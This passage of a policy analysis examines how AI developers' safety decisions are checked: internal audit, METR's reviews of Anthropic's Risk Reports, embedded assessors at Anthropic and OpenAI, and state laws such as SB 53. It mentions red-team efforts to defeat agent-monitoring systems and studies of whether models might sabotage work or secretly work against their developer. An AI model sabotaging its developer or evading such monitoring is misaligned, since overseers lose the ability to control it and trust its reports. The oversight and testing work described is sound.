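He conceded that auditors add friction, that senior management can capture them, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last problem is acute at AI developers, because few people know both how to audit a company and how to tell a thorough hacking test from a lazy one. Those who do may well have worked with the teams they would audit. Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief auditor, employed by the company, who brings in outside specialists and gives each only the information they need.

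An AI developer could easily copy the British proposal to give non-executive directors a say before a bank dismisses its head of audit. Capture is harder to prevent, because the auditor would still depend on managers for cooperation and on directors for action. Even known problems can go unfixed, as many had when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic asks outsiders to review parts of its Risk Reports, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used its own power to request an external review of the August 2026 report.

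METR has reviewed more of this material than anyone else, starting with a pilot in October 2025. For its March 2026 review, METR used an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, along with other material. It then reviewed a revised copy and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences between them. This is good practice because readers can see what changed.

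METR's next review was more critical. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. The claim could still be true, but someone inside Anthropic had accepted an argument that outsiders with access to non-public material found inadequate.

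METR published that review on 8 May, about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and too late to affect the release. It assessed the company's case rather than who inside Anthropic had accepted it or whether anybody had objected.

Outsiders have also tested AI companies' monitoring of their internal agents. METR's *Updates* page reports that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR and Redwood staff did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Reviewers who rely on this monitoring can miss dangers that it fails to detect.

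### A dispute over Anthropic's threshold

METR's most important review so far appeared on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR interviewed staff and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

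A recent Anthropic system card put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's comparable figure was 1.9 because it included models that the company hadn't released. Reviewers who saw only the public models would have underestimated the trend.

This matters for Anthropic's own policy, which has a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress, measured against 2018 to 2024. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already (thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her). The figures are not conclusive. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the rate to about 1.8 times, just short of a doubling. METR also used a different baseline from the policy and warned that its index might exaggerate real improvement. Still, Anthropic now has to explain its answer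 to people who have seen some of the evidence.

Readers of METR's report have to take its conclusions on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that its report failed to make the evidence transparent. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could have given competitors "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also said that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions, and promised a report on how far the company is following its policy.

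His argument is reasonable as far as the public is concerned, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic's directors, who are entitled to see the company's secrets. If assessors always sent the board their full report, redactions would keep information from competitors but not from the directors, who can overrule the executives.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Its dependence on that access is therefore a bigger worry than money. An assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that a similar concern had affected some of their editing.

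### Embedded assessors at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside assessors in AI companies for the long term, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Embedded assessors can read drafts, question the person who ran a test, and come back a month later to see what happened, so they don't have to rely on the company's finished report.

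Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

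Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This may be more useful than the laptops, because a reviewer whose objection had no effect can mention it to an assessor informally, without filing a complaint or accusing anyone of a breach.

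METR is the only assessor with this much access. Anthropic is creating three tiers of assessors, and those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Favourable reviews from this tier deserve less weight because Anthropic could withhold bad ones.

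Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but less power than bank examiners, because Anthropic chose it and no law obliges the company to act on its findings. According to NDTV, Reuters had reported earlier the same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what assessors could publish. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

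It is too early to judge the programme by its results. METR's November report came from separate work that began before the programme did.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described third-party assessments as evaluations of the company's models, meant to support claims about capabilities and safeguards. The new agreements also cover training and internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began.

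| Assessor | Main question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against OpenAI, and would it notice? | Six people for four months; agreed models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Did the largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that OpenAI missed? | Versions of the model saved during that run, with its training and monitoring records | Findings, with redactions |
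| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's tests of alignment, and what do they miss? | Six weeks; selected models, test results and safety case documents; approved researchers | Findings, but nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What can a model's internal workings reveal during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

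These are useful questions, and OpenAI picked capable organisations to answer them. Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and run its own experiments. Goodfire's role is the least like an audit, since it mainly helps OpenAI find and fix problems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thought this role looked a lot like contract work.

Critics have focused on whom the assessors can talk to. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). If someone who isn't on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the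 company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* includes her comments and OpenAI's reply.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule protects the company from gossip and honest misunderstandings. But an engineer who tells Apollo that a manager dismissed a warning in a meeting may have no document to prove it. To speak to Apollo at all, the engineer would have to be on OpenAI's list or approach Apollo knowing that the company would find out. Few people would do that weeks after OpenAI fired three colleagues in a dispute over contact with outsiders.

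OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely for being unfavourable. That promise is valuable but hard to enforce, because the company decides which reason applies and an assessor can't evaluate a document it hasn't seen.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour and had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

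OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Its spokesperson said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and can get company statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

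Outside access also creates a security risk for the company, because an assessor with access to several AI companies is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk is a good reason to restrict access to model weights and source code, but a weaker reason to restrict who can talk to the safety staff.

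OpenAI's critics are right that the four outside assessors don't have the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. The choice of questions matters just as much for checking internal review. As thezvi notes, none of the assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They might find that a test is weak, but they aren't examining whether the SAG had said so. Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, comes closest, since it should include information on how test results affect release decisions.

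Assessors with more access also need more people. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Six people with full access to a company the size of OpenAI would also have too much material to analyze themselves, so they would need to be able to ask staff where to look.

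### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring internal audit. Under its eighth commitment, on responsibility for systemic risk, a company must decide and document who is responsible for assessing whether its risk processes are adequate, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, according to Gomez and colleagues. The company can use its own staff or outsiders for the assessment. The code also calls for a healthy risk culture, which includes not retaliating against staff who share information about systemic risks with the authorities.

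A director who has a report on whether the SAG's process works can check internal review much better than one who sees only the executives' summary. The main weakness is that the company still decides how demanding the assessment is. Meta declined to sign the code but is still subject to the AI Act's underlying duties.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally, and what internal governance ensures that staff follow the process. The law doesn't specify who should sit on a review group or whether the group should have a veto, so a company could comply by describing an advisory group that the chief executive can ignore.

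The law bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could later recover a redacted objection, but only if someone had included it in the original document.

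SB 53's strongest provisions protect reviewers who report concerns. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

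Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused in the report. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This puts much of the burden of proof on the employer, whereas in the shuttle cases it fell on the engineers.

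A reviewer who thinks a model is only moderately dangerous, or that the tests were sloppy, may not meet the law's standard for protection. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside assessors such as METR, so an employee who confides in an embedded assessor would have to rely on the company's own promises or on other laws.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. A shorter deadline gives staff less time to argue about whether something counts as an incident. It would also force someone to decide quickly who has the authority to report, the kind of question OpenAI hadn't settled before the Hugging Face attack. But incident reports cover events that have already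 gone wrong, so the state wouldn't normally learn from them that a company had ignored a reviewer's advice if no harm followed.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for audits from 2028. Comparing a company's published framework with its published reports would reveal little that a careful journalist couldn't find, but auditors who can read internal reviewers' recommendations and interview the people who wrote them could establish whether the company's leadership had overruled them.

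A national law could replace this patchwork. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Institute for Security + Technology, an American think tank. In September, OpenAI also backed two Californian bills, one to build up independent safety assessment and one to set standards for AI auditors. Such standards would partly address the complaint that companies choose their own examiners. Public companies also choose their financial auditors, but those auditors must be licensed and can lose their licences.

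### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures are close to what a bank regulator would ask for, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, which it describes as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). If so, a company can make progress on the accord without letting any outsider examine its release decisions. The accord may still help board members who want an auditor, because they can now point out that the company has promised the president one. That is harder for an executive to dismiss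 than a suggestion from an academic paper.

### What each measure could verify

The table applies the four tests to each measure. "Yes" means that someone using the measure could check the point if the company chose or was required to cooperate.

| Measure | Did reviewers learn of the danger? | Did they say so? | Did the decision change? | Is there a record others can check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
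| Internal audit | Partly; can trace warnings that someone wrote down | Yes | Partly; can find overruled advice | Yes, for the board |
| METR's reviews of Risk Reports | Yes, by checking the evidence | No | No | Partly, after redactions |
| METR embedded at Anthropic | Yes | Yes, from staff and internal systems | Probably, if METR looks into it | Yes, after redactions |
| Apollo and METR at OpenAI | Yes, on the agreed questions | Little | No | Partly, after redactions |
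| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes, by checking the tests | No | Perhaps, in the 2027 assessment | Partly |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Yes, mainly for OpenAI's use | No | No | Little |
| EU code of practice | Partly, through assessments of the process | Partly | No | Yes, for the board |
| California's SB 53 | Partly | Yes, through protected reports | No | Yes, including unredacted documents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Partly, after an incident | No | No | Partly |
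| Illinois's SB 315 | Depends on the audits | Depends on the audits | Depends on the audits | Probably |
| White House Accord | Depends on the auditor | Depends on the auditor | Depends on the auditor | Not enforceable |

The third test is the hardest for any of them, partly because people can revise the file after the decision. A company could address this with little effort by sending each recommendation to an outside assessor or a director on the day the reviewers sign it, before the executive responds. The recipient wouldn't need access to the model and could keep the document confidential. If the company later announced that it had followed its safety process in releasing a model, at least one person outside management would know what the reviewers had recommended.
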